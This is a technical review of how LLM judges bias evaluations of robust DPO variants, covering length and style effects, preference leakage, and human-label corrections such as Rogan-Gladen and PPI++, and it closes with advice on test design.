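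Length control also does not correct for formatting. Suppose a variant uses markdown on an additional 5% of prompts compared with DPO, and the comparison answers are in plain prose but otherwise equally good. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's markdown score of 0.72, a formatted answer wins 86% of the time instead of 50%, so the variant's win rate rises by $0.05 \times 36 = 1.8$ points. Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression could include other features, such as the presence of lists. That would correct for formatting, but with the same risk of removing real improvements.

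### When a bias cancels between two models

A biased judge can still compare two models fairly if the bias helps both equally. Let $b_R$ and $b_D$ be the shifts in log-odds that the robust variant and DPO get from their length and style. If both win rates are near $p$, the error in the variant's lead is about

$$p(1-p)\,(b_R - b_D)$$

This is zero if the two models write alike, however strong the judge's preferences are. The error in the robustness gain is about

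$$p(1-p)\,\big[(b_R - b_D)_{\text{noise}} - (b_R - b_D)_{\text{clean}}\big]$$

A variant that always writes 50 words more than DPO therefore has a biased lead but a roughly unbiased robustness gain. This is an advantage of the difference of differences over the simple lead.

The length bias doesn't cancel if label noise changes the length of one method's answers more than the other's. This could plausibly happen because DPO's weaker training signal under noise may lead to shorter answers, while a variant such as rDPO rescales the signal and may keep its usual length. If the two methods' answers differ by 25 words under noise but not on clean data, Hu and colleagues' figures suggest the bias would add 2 to 3 points to the measured robustness gain near a 50% win rate and about 1 point near 90%. A judge that penalizes wordiness would reduce the measured gain instead.

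Experimenters can check for this by reporting the average answer length for all four models. Two papers do this in part. Afzali and colleagues give answer lengths for rDPO, cDPO and CNRPO but report no run on clean labels. Lu and colleagues give both lengths and LC win rates for BCO but add no label noise. In their results, length explains little of the difference between BCO and DPO. In raw win rate, BCO trails DPO by 1.6 points on Tulu2 and leads by 1.4 on Llama 3, and length control changes these gaps by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

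## When the judge shares the preferences of the training data

A model can learn a judge's preferences directly from its training labels. If GPT-4 labels the training pairs and later judges the trained model, the model learns to produce features that GPT-4 scores highly, whether or not users want them. Many tests of robust DPO have some overlap of this kind. This overlap is often acceptable when experimenters flip labels artificially, but it can reverse the result when they test a preference shift.

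### How judges and labels overlap

Sometimes the same model labels the training data and judges the trained models. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Liang and colleagues trained ROPO on these labels and also used GPT-4 as the judge. In the public-health test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote the candidate formulas, labelled the pairs and judged the trained models. It also wrote the formulas that the trained models had to beat.

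The judge and the source of the training labels can also overlap by belonging to the same model family. Devanathan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo's labels for some of their models and GPT-4 as the judge for all of them. The link is less direct in Kim and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, where GPT-4o-mini was the judge and the labels came from Eurus-7B. Eurus-7B is a reward model that its developers trained for UltraFeedback, so GPT-4's preferences probably influenced its labels. Kim and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, which hides the connection.

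The same reward model can also choose the preferred answers for training and score the new answers afterwards. Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM for both steps, and a single classifier for both in their emotion test. Kim and colleagues don't name the reward model that scored their UltraFeedback answers, but it was probably Eurus again.

| Test | Source of the training labels | Judge or scorer | Overlap |
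|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Same model |
| DPO-PRO, public health | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Same model |
| cDPO, GAIR | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4 | Same family |
| DPO-PRO, UltraFeedback, judged | Eurus-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Same family, indirectly |
| DPO-PRO, UltraFeedback, scored | Eurus-7B | Probably Eurus-7B | Same reward model |
| KLDPO and WDPO, emotions | Emotion classifier | Emotion classifier | Same reward model, new weights |
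| KLDPO and WDPO, five objectives | ArmoRM | ArmoRM | Same reward model, partly new objectives |
| ROPO, TL;DR | People | GPT-4 | None |
| Dr. DPO, HH | People | GPT-4 | None |

The overlap is closest when the same reward model labels the training data and judges the outputs, because it scores both in exactly the same way. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback by rating answers on separate scales, but as a judge it picks the better of two answers, so its verdicts may differ somewhat from its labels. ROPO's largest robustness gains came on TL;DR, where people supplied the labels, so overlap can't explain them.

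### Do judges favour their own answers?

Research on this problem began with judges that grade their own answers. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models recognize and favour their own answers, and that models better at recognizing their answers favour them more. A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality and counts only the difference as bias.

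*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 20 judges on 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs that other models wrote.

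The scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, which consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, to -0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did so in 19% against a baseline of 42%. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no clear bias. Scores can also differ between versions of one model, as with DeepSeek-V3.2 at +0.23 and an earlier DeepSeek-V3 at +0.02.

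The scores from GPT-5 and Gemini had a rank correlation of only 0.66, so some "equally good" pairs probably differed in quality. The baseline also doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues write that it does. The choice of target answer in the baseline pairs is arbitrary, so the baseline is about half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that writes long answers and prefers them would therefore still appear to favour itself. None of the 20 judges is a GPT model, although most papers on robust DPO use one.

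Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of written answers, which removes most stylistic clues. Self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. Judges in robust DPO tests are normally given no such labels, so any bias towards a related model has to come from the text of that model's answers.

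### Preference leakage

In most tests of robust DPO, the judge grades a model that has learned from the judge's own labels. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a judge favours such "students". GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They then had all three large models judge the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

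If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. So when win rates are near 50%, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates in percentage points. The table averages the two benchmarks.

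| Models that taught and judged | Leakage with Mistral-7B (%) | Leakage with Qwen-2.5-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | -0.1 | 1.7 |

The measure only detects differences between two judges, so GPT-4o and Llama may have near-zero scores because they share preferences, not because they are unbiased. A high score also doesn't show which judge is closer to human opinion. Li and colleagues checked this separately with pairs that people had labelled. When GPT-4 judged models related to it, such as Vicuna, its error rate in their favour was 17.8 points higher than its error rate against them.

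Students that learned from labels showed much less leakage than students that copied whole answers. Li and colleagues trained Mistral on human-written data, then used DPO to train one student on GPT-4o's labels of answer pairs and another on Gemini's. The leakage score was 5.2% for these students (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval), compared with 23.6% for students that copied whole answers. The difference makes sense because a label only records a choice between two answers, while a full answer contains the wording and format of the model that wrote it. If the two judges disagree on 30% of pairs, the standard error is roughly 2.4 points on Arena-Hard and 1.9 on AlpacaEval, so only the Arena-Hard result is clearly above sampling noise.

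Leakage within a model family was also smaller. The leakage score was 8.9% when GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged student models trained to copy answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues didn't test a related judge with DPO, but if DPO reduced these scores in the same proportion, they would be about 2% and 0.6%.

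The judges did no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers. But a small trained classifier could tell in 82% of cases which of the three models had taught the student, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. In a test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Some of the remaining leakage may be a preference for content, which would be harder to call a bias.

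Tsai and colleagues came closer to the usual DPO setting. They trained models with Direct Nash Optimization, which repeats DPO on fresh answers from the current model, and varied which model rated those answers. One rater was GPT-4o, which was also the judge throughout. The other was Llama 3.1 70B for the Llama student and Mistral Large for the Mistral student.

| Student and opponent | Raw win rate, GPT-4o labels | Raw win rate, other labels | LC win rate, GPT-4o labels | LC win rate, other labels |
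|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o | 48.3 | 47.5 | 45.3 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4-0613 | 74.6 | 71.8 | 70.2 | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B against GPT-4o | 18.5 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| Mistral 7B against GPT-4-0613 | 37.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 38.7 |

Using GPT-4o's labels raised the raw win rate by an average of 0.8 points, which is well within sampling noise. The length-controlled (LC) differences are larger for Llama, at 5 and 11 points, but they may reflect better labels as well as GPT-4o's preferences. In the runs that used its labels, GPT-4o also wrote one candidate answer to each prompt, so those students could learn from its text. Tsai and colleagues didn't record the source of these answers in the other runs, and they trained each model only once.

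This suggests that overlap through labels alone adds much less than overlap through copied text, a few points at most. Still, many reported robustness gains are about that size.

### GPT-4's labels against human labels

Devanathan and colleagues reported a result that looks like leakage. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO scored 6.99 after training on GPT-4-Turbo's labels for GAIR and 6.72 after training on human labels for the same data. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 favoured the model trained on labels from a related model, so they asked three in-house annotators to compare 160 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which.

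By the annotators' majority vote, the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels won 63 comparisons and lost 46, with 51 ties. This result is in the same direction as GPT-4's, and Devanathan and colleagues took it as agreement. But the lead is only $17/\sqrt{109} = 1.6$ standard errors, so the votes are also compatible with two equally good models. The gap of 0.27 on MT-Bench is within sampling noise too.

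Other results in the paper make both explanations doubtful. The model still scored 6.98 when 75% of GPT-4-Turbo's labels were flipped, so its high score can't have depended on learning GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. With only a quarter or half of the data, training on the human labels worked slightly better. It also worked better with IPO, another variant of DPO, although both IPO models scored far below the model they started from. Tuning $\beta$ raised the score of DPO trained on the human labels to 7.18, above the untuned score with GPT-4-Turbo's labels. The experiment is too noisy to show that LLM labels are better than human ones, or that GPT-4 was biased.

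### A fair target for flipped labels

Experiments that flip preference labels at random test how much of the original preference a method can recover. A judge that agrees with the original labels is a fair way to measure this, even if those preferences are odd. This agreement can also make the test more sensitive, because the judge scores responses by the same preferences that the flips corrupt in the training data.

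This makes the public-health result harder to explain, because weakening GPT-4o-mini's labels should have lowered DPO-PRO's win rate instead of raising it.

Natural errors are different because the judge may repeat them. Suppose GPT-4's labels disagree with users on 20 of every 100 pairs, always for the same reason. DPO learns all the labels, while a perfectly robust method learns what users want. The table shows how many of every 100 pairs each method labels the same way as GPT-4, and how many the same way as users.

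| Method | Agrees with GPT-4 | Agrees with users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 100 | 80 |
| Perfectly robust method | 80 | 100 |

When GPT-4 both labels the training data and judges the outputs, a method that corrects GPT-4's stable biases looks worse than one that reproduces them. A method can still raise its win rate by ignoring errors that GPT-4 made inconsistently in the labels. So ROPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback's original labels can't come from correcting stable biases.

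### The wrong target for shifted preferences

In a test of preference shift, a judge that shares the training labels' preferences represents the people who supplied the labels rather than the people who now use the model. In an example from Xu and colleagues, most of the people who supply the labels prefer one answer, but the population that uses the model prefers another.

Group A likes short answers and group B likes detailed ones. Against a fixed comparison answer, a short answer wins 70% of the time with group A and 30% with group B, while a detailed answer wins 40% of the time with group A and 70% with group B. Group A supplied 90% of the training labels but makes up 30% of the eventual users. A model trained with DPO follows the majority in the training labels closely and gives short answers to 90% of prompts. A model trained with a robust variant of DPO follows the majority less closely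 and gives short answers to 60%.

| Method | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B | Win rate, training mix | Win rate, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.0 | 34.0 | 63.7 | 43.9 |
| Robust variant | 58.0 | 46.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |

The new users prefer the robust variant by 5.7 points, so its robustness gain is $5.7 - (-6.9) = 12.6$ points. A judge that chooses like the training labels would show only DPO's 6.9-point lead, and testing on more prompts would just estimate that wrong answer more precisely. The robust variant is the better choice once group B makes up more than 43% of users.

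The judge has to reflect the new users' preferences, and choosing one from a different model family than the labeller doesn't ensure that, since it may also share group A's preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that LLM judges have quite different preferences and warns that overall agreement with people can hide these differences.

Xu and colleagues' emotion test avoids the problem because the classifier scores the answers with new weights on anger and fear. Their ArmoRM test avoids it only in part. Three of its five objectives were new, but if ArmoRM overrates polished wording on every objective, a model that learns to polish its wording from the labels will also score well on the new ones.

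### When the overlap cancels

The usual defence is that all the compared models learned from the same labels and faced the same judge. As with length bias, the effect does cancel if it is equal for both models, which here means that they learned the labels equally well. Let $B$ be the number of points that a model gains by fully learning the judge's peculiar preferences, and let $f$ be the share of them that it actually learns. The overlap then changes the robust variant's lead over DPO by

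$$B\,(f_R - f_D)$$

and its robustness gain by the value of this expression under noise minus its value on clean data. But robust losses exist to change how closely a model fits its labels. DPO-PRO holds the model back on uncertain pairs, while rDPO pushes it harder than DPO does. In the example with two groups, both methods used the same labels and the same judge, and the judge still favoured DPO because it had fitted the majority more closely.

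Li and colleagues' DPO experiment gives a rough value for $B$. If the fair result lies midway between the two judges' results, each judge overrates its own student by half the leakage score, or about 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 3.9 on Arena-Hard. If DPO learns all of the judge's preferences on clean labels and a variant learns only 70% of them, the variant would then lose 0.4 to 1.2 points for a reason that users may not care about.

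Flipped labels can widen the difference. With 40% of labels flipped, an ideally trained DPO model keeps only 20% of each preference's distance from an even split, while an ideal rDPO model keeps all of it. If $f$ falls in the same proportion, the overlap adds $0.8B$ to rDPO's robustness gain, or 1 to 3 points. rDPO would have recovered more of the original labels, but users who don't share the judge's taste would not benefit from those points. Real models are far from these ideals, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

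## Checking judges against human labels and designing an adequate test

Biases from length, style or shared labels matter because they make a judge's verdicts differ from the choices people would make. Researchers measure this difference by having people and the judge compare the same pairs of answers. They can also use a sample of these human labels to correct a win rate, but the sample has to be very large when the gain is only a few points.

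### Agreement on close pairs

In the best-known comparison of an LLM judge with human labels, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench pairs when neither side declared a tie, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. But the six chatbots compared ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

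High agreement between a judge and human labels can be almost meaningless when people strongly prefer one model. If people prefer model A on 90% of prompts, a judge that always picks A agrees with them 90% of the time without reading the answers. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is more informative. Sensitivity is the share of a model's human-labeled wins that the judge also counts as wins, and specificity is the share of its human-labeled losses that the judge also counts as losses. For model A, the judge that always picks A has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

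These figures for closely matched models come from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The study took Chatbot Arena user votes on Claude Opus 4 against three rivals and had two judges compare the same answers. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Opponent | Claude's win rate with users (%) | Judge | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Agreement (%) |
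|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3 | GPT-4o-mini | 69 | 74 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3 | GPT-5.2 | 67 | 47 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | GPT-5.2 | 82 | 64 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.1 | GPT-4o-mini | 70 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.1 | GPT-5.2 | 64 | 50 | 56 |

Guessing would give 50%. Each row has only 41 to 49 votes, so each sensitivity or specificity estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, but the overall pattern is clear enough. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a much weaker judge, Llama 3 8B, agreed with Arena votes 62.9% of the time.

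Judges also disagree more when the models are alike. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), LLM judges agreed with one another on 78% of comparisons on average, and least often when comparing Qwen3-32B with the smaller Qwen3-14B. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a small public dataset in which GPT-4.1-nano scored each answer separately. The judge gave both answers the same score in 12 of 14 pairs from near-identical systems, but in only 2 of 20 pairs where one system was deliberately unhelpful. A robust variant and plain DPO, trained from the same model on the same data, resemble the near-identical systems.

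Some of this disagreement comes from people disagreeing with each other about close pairs, rather than from judge error. Suppose the share of people who prefer the first answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. Two random people then agree 67% of the time, and a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 75% of the time, which is the highest rate any judge could reach against single votes.

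### How mistakes shrink a difference

Let $\theta$ be a model's true win rate, as people would decide it, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge reports a win either because it recognizes a true win or because it mistakes a loss for one, so the expected win rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0)$$

If the judge has the same error rates on the robust variant and on DPO, the constant $1-q_0$ cancels when one subtracts their win rates:

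$$p_R - p_D = (q_0+q_1-1)(\theta_R-\theta_D)$$

The factor $J = q_0+q_1-1$ is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, $J$ is 0.6, and a true difference of 2 points appears as 1.2. Near a 50% win rate, the verdicts are still as noisy, so detecting the difference takes $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many prompts. The measured robustness gain is also 0.6 times the true gain, so the minimum detectable gain of 7 to 10 points on AlpacaEval corresponds to a true gain of 12 to 17 points.

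The six rows above have an average $J$ of 0.27. At that value, a 2-point gain appears as 0.5 points, and the sample must be 14 times as large to detect it. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that error rates stay fixed as a model improves. In the evenly spread example, the majority-following judge has a $J$ of 0.5 against single votes. If every answer improves enough to win over another 2% of people, the judge's win rate also rises by 2 points, rather than the 1 point that the formula predicts. Having several people label each pair helps to separate the judge's errors from ordinary differences in taste.

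A judge can also exaggerate a difference. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an LLM judge and a human rater scored 20 pairs of programs and ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gap in the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large as the human's. With only one human rater, we can't tell which was wrong. The rank correlation alone would have hidden this disagreement, so a check against human labels should also compare the size of the gap.

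### How a judge can create a gain

The cancellation above fails if the judge makes different mistakes on the two models. Suppose both models truly win 50% of the time and the judge has 80% sensitivity for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for DPO and 0.76 for the variant. The reported win rates are

$$p_D = 0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 50\%$$

$$p_R = 0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.24 = 52\%$$

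The variant's 2-point gain comes from the judge rating slightly more of its bad answers as good, perhaps because they are longer or sound more confident. Adding prompts only makes this false lead look more certain. If the false lead appears under noise but not on clean data, it inflates the measured robustness gain.

Ruling out such a small difference in error rates takes many human labels. Detecting a gap between 0.80 and 0.76 with 80% probability requires about 1,700 true losses, and therefore about 3,400 human-labelled comparisons, per model.

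*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger gaps between real models. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, which have known answers. In mathematics, Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points, but the judges put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind. In biology, it was ahead by 4.8 points, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The confidence intervals for all four estimates excluded the true difference. The judges' $J$ in biology was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

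Two fine-tuned versions of the same model should differ less than Gemma and Qwen do. Still, a judge's errors can depend on quality as well as style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because the judge and the model share some wrong answers. If label noise makes the DPO model's answers worse, the judge's error rates on them may change too.

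High overall agreement with human labels does not prevent false positives. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated biased judges in experiments with no true difference. With yes-or-no verdicts and a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, conventionally considered "almost perfect", about 37% of tests were significant instead of the intended 5%. On rating scales, the risk was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, probably because a consistent judge produces little random noise, so even a small bias can produce a significant result.

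### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, one can solve the first equation above for the true win rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For a win rate, it has four steps:

1. Have people label a random sample of the comparisons.
2. Estimate the judge's sensitivity from the labelled wins and its specificity from the labelled losses.
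3. Run the judge on all the test prompts to get its raw win rate $\hat p$.
4. Calculate $\hat\theta = (\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1)/(\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1)$.

With a raw win rate of 56% and both error rates at 20%, the corrected win rate is $0.36/0.6 = 60\%$. The correction enlarges the noise along with the difference. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

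where $n$ is the number of judged prompts and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled wins and losses. With 805 prompts, 200 labels and the same judge, the standard error near 50% is 5.6 points. Throwing the judge away and averaging the 200 human labels would give 3.5 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which the corrected estimate beats human labels alone. At a true win rate of 50% and with unlimited judge verdicts, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both, though higher sensitivity can make up for lower specificity, and vice versa. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate, so whether the condition is met depends on the task as well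 as the judge.

Their other Arena test estimated win rates for six older chatbots, using people's votes on a random 10% of the comparisons to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on the rest. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of repetitions, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The added noise could also make the ranking less accurate. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts put all six models in the right order in 86% of repetitions, while its corrected verdicts did so in only 46%. With 40% of the comparisons labelled, correction raised the share of repetitions with the right order from 61% to 75%.

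### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels differently. Instead of estimating the judge's error rates, it starts from the human result and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on other prompts. A refined version called PPI++ estimates the win rate as

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

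Here $\bar Y$ is the model's win rate among the human labels, and the two $\hat p$ are the judge's win rates on the unlabelled and labelled comparisons. Suppose people prefer the variant in 52% of the labelled comparisons, and the judge prefers it in 55% of the same comparisons and 57% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample seems to understate the variant's win rate by 2 points. With $\lambda = 1$, which is ordinary PPI, the estimate is therefore 54%. PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. With a poor judge, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate stays close to the human win rate.

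An estimator based on the efficient influence function (EIF) replaces each judge verdict with the probability, learned from the human labels, that a person would call it a win. If people agree with 70% of the judge's "win" verdicts, each one counts as 0.7 of a win. The estimator then corrects the resulting win rate by the average difference that remains between the human labels and these probabilities in the labelled sample. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, this estimator, PPI++ and maximum likelihood are equally precise and at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen.

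How much the judge adds depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and people's. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that the combination is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

Near a 50% win rate, $\rho$ is about equal to $J$. With 2,000 comparisons, 200 of them labelled, and a judge that is right 80% of the time, combining the judge's verdicts with the 200 labels gives an estimate as precise as 296 labels would give alone. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Five of the six rows in the table of close pairs have a $\rho^2$ below 0.2.

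The real-data test by Chen and colleagues shows what this means in practice. They used votes on a random 10% of the comparisons for each pair of models. The 90% intervals had the following average widths:

| Estimator | Width of the 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++, EIF and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 |
| Ordinary PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 |

An interval 27 points wide extends more than 13 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to detect a gain of a few points. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval 24 to 26 points wide. The judges' several hundred extra verdicts therefore did not visibly improve precision, though they would have helped more on an easier task.

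Lee and colleagues still favour Rogan-Gladen because, unlike PPI, it stays unbiased when the labelled sample has a different share of wins from the test set. But that advantage requires the judge's error rates to stay constant, which is doubtful when one set of labels serves two models. In Fiedler's mathematics test, correcting with shared labels worsened the raw error from about -5 points to -9 with one judge and from -4 to -6 with the other. PPI++ with separate labels for each model came within about a point of the truth. In biology, it got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead by 8 to 10 points, so no correction fully removed the error from a judge that poor. For robust DPO, the safest choice is PPI++ with a random sample of labels from every trained condition. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a related significance test that allows for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error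 rates.

### A test for a 3-point robustness gain

The test needs four arms: plain DPO and the robust variant, each trained on the original labels and on labels with 40% flipped. A short pilot should first confirm that the flips hurt DPO substantially. If DPO loses only 4 points, the variant would have to prevent three-quarters of that loss to gain 3 points, so a different dataset would be more informative.

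Each arm gets the same number of tuning attempts, including any spent on the variant's extra settings, on prompts and seeds that the final test doesn't use. Eight attempts per arm add 32 training runs. The final model from every run then answers the same prompts once each, and a judge compares each answer with a fixed answer to that prompt, with the two shown in random order. Running the same test on the model from before preference training checks whether a variant looks robust only because it learned little.

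Any validated judge will do if people supplied the training labels. If a language model supplied them, the judge should come from a different model family than the labeler, and its agreement with people still needs checking. The experimenters report the average answer length in all four arms and give length-controlled win rates only as a secondary result. This is because correcting for length can also do harm, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found for summaries.

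The number of runs this takes depends mainly on how much results vary between seeds. The table assumes that the models' chances of winning are spread evenly across prompts and correlate at 0.9 between arms, and it requires an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Gain as it appears to the judge | SD between runs | Prompts | Runs per arm | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.5 | 2,000 | 13 | 52 |
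| 3 points | 2.0 | 2,000 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 points | 2.5 | 2,000 | 29 | 116 |
| 1.8 points | 2.0 | 5,000 | 51 | 204 |

The last row is for a true gain of 3 points, which a judge with $J = 0.6$ would measure as 1.8. The second row is a reasonable plan for a claim about one judge's preferences. It requires 160,000 verdicts, and at Li's price for a 7-billion-parameter model, the 80 final runs cost about $1,400, excluding judging and tuning.

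Collecting enough human labels is the hard part. If people label 500 prompts in all four arms, for 2,000 judgments, and the judge disagrees with them 20% of the time, the estimated effect of the judge's errors on the robustness gain has a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a badly biased judge, but not to show that a 3-point gain is real. Detecting a 3-point gain from human labels alone would take about 6,100 prompts, or 24,000 judgments, even if results didn't vary between training runs. Adding a judge that is right 80% of the time would reduce the number of human judgments needed by little more than a quarter.

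The smaller human sample is worth collecting, but the published claim should be limited to a gain measured by this judge and a wide interval for the gain measured by people. Arawjo advises labelling the same randomly chosen prompts in every arm and never using those labels to adjust the judge's instructions. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ separately for each model, with intervals.

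Before the final runs, the experimenters should write an analysis plan that names the robustness gain at 40% flips as the main result and specifies the judge's exact version and instructions, the number of runs, and the treatment of ties and failed runs. The treatment of ties matters because some methods for removing judge bias turn moderate differences into ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that this can hide real improvements. The experimenters should compute the gain's confidence interval by resampling both runs and prompts. The variant should count as a success only if that interval lies above zero and the variant has a higher win rate than DPO on the flipped labels.

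### When a simulated preference is better

Many claims about robust losses can be tested without an LLM judge. To test whether a modified loss recovers a preference from corrupted labels, experimenters can define the preference themselves with a fixed reward function. They label the training pairs with this function, flip a known share of the labels, and score the trained models' answers with the same function. $J$ is then 1 by definition, the clean labels contain no errors, and scoring answers to more prompts takes very little compute.

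Only the variation between training runs then limits the test. With an SD of 2 points, detecting a 3-point robustness gain takes 14 runs per arm, or 56 in total. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, those runs would cost less than $60 in computing at Li's price, so a team could repeat the experiment at several flip rates and with both random and systematic errors.

Simulation is an even better fit for preference shift, where a general-purpose judge may reflect the wrong users' preferences. An LLM judge told to imitate the new users would first need to be validated against their labels.

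A simulated gain doesn't show that people would notice an improvement in a chat model, so claims about users still need human labels. But if a variant shows no gain in a simulation built to match its assumptions, there is little reason to pay for 24,000 human labels.
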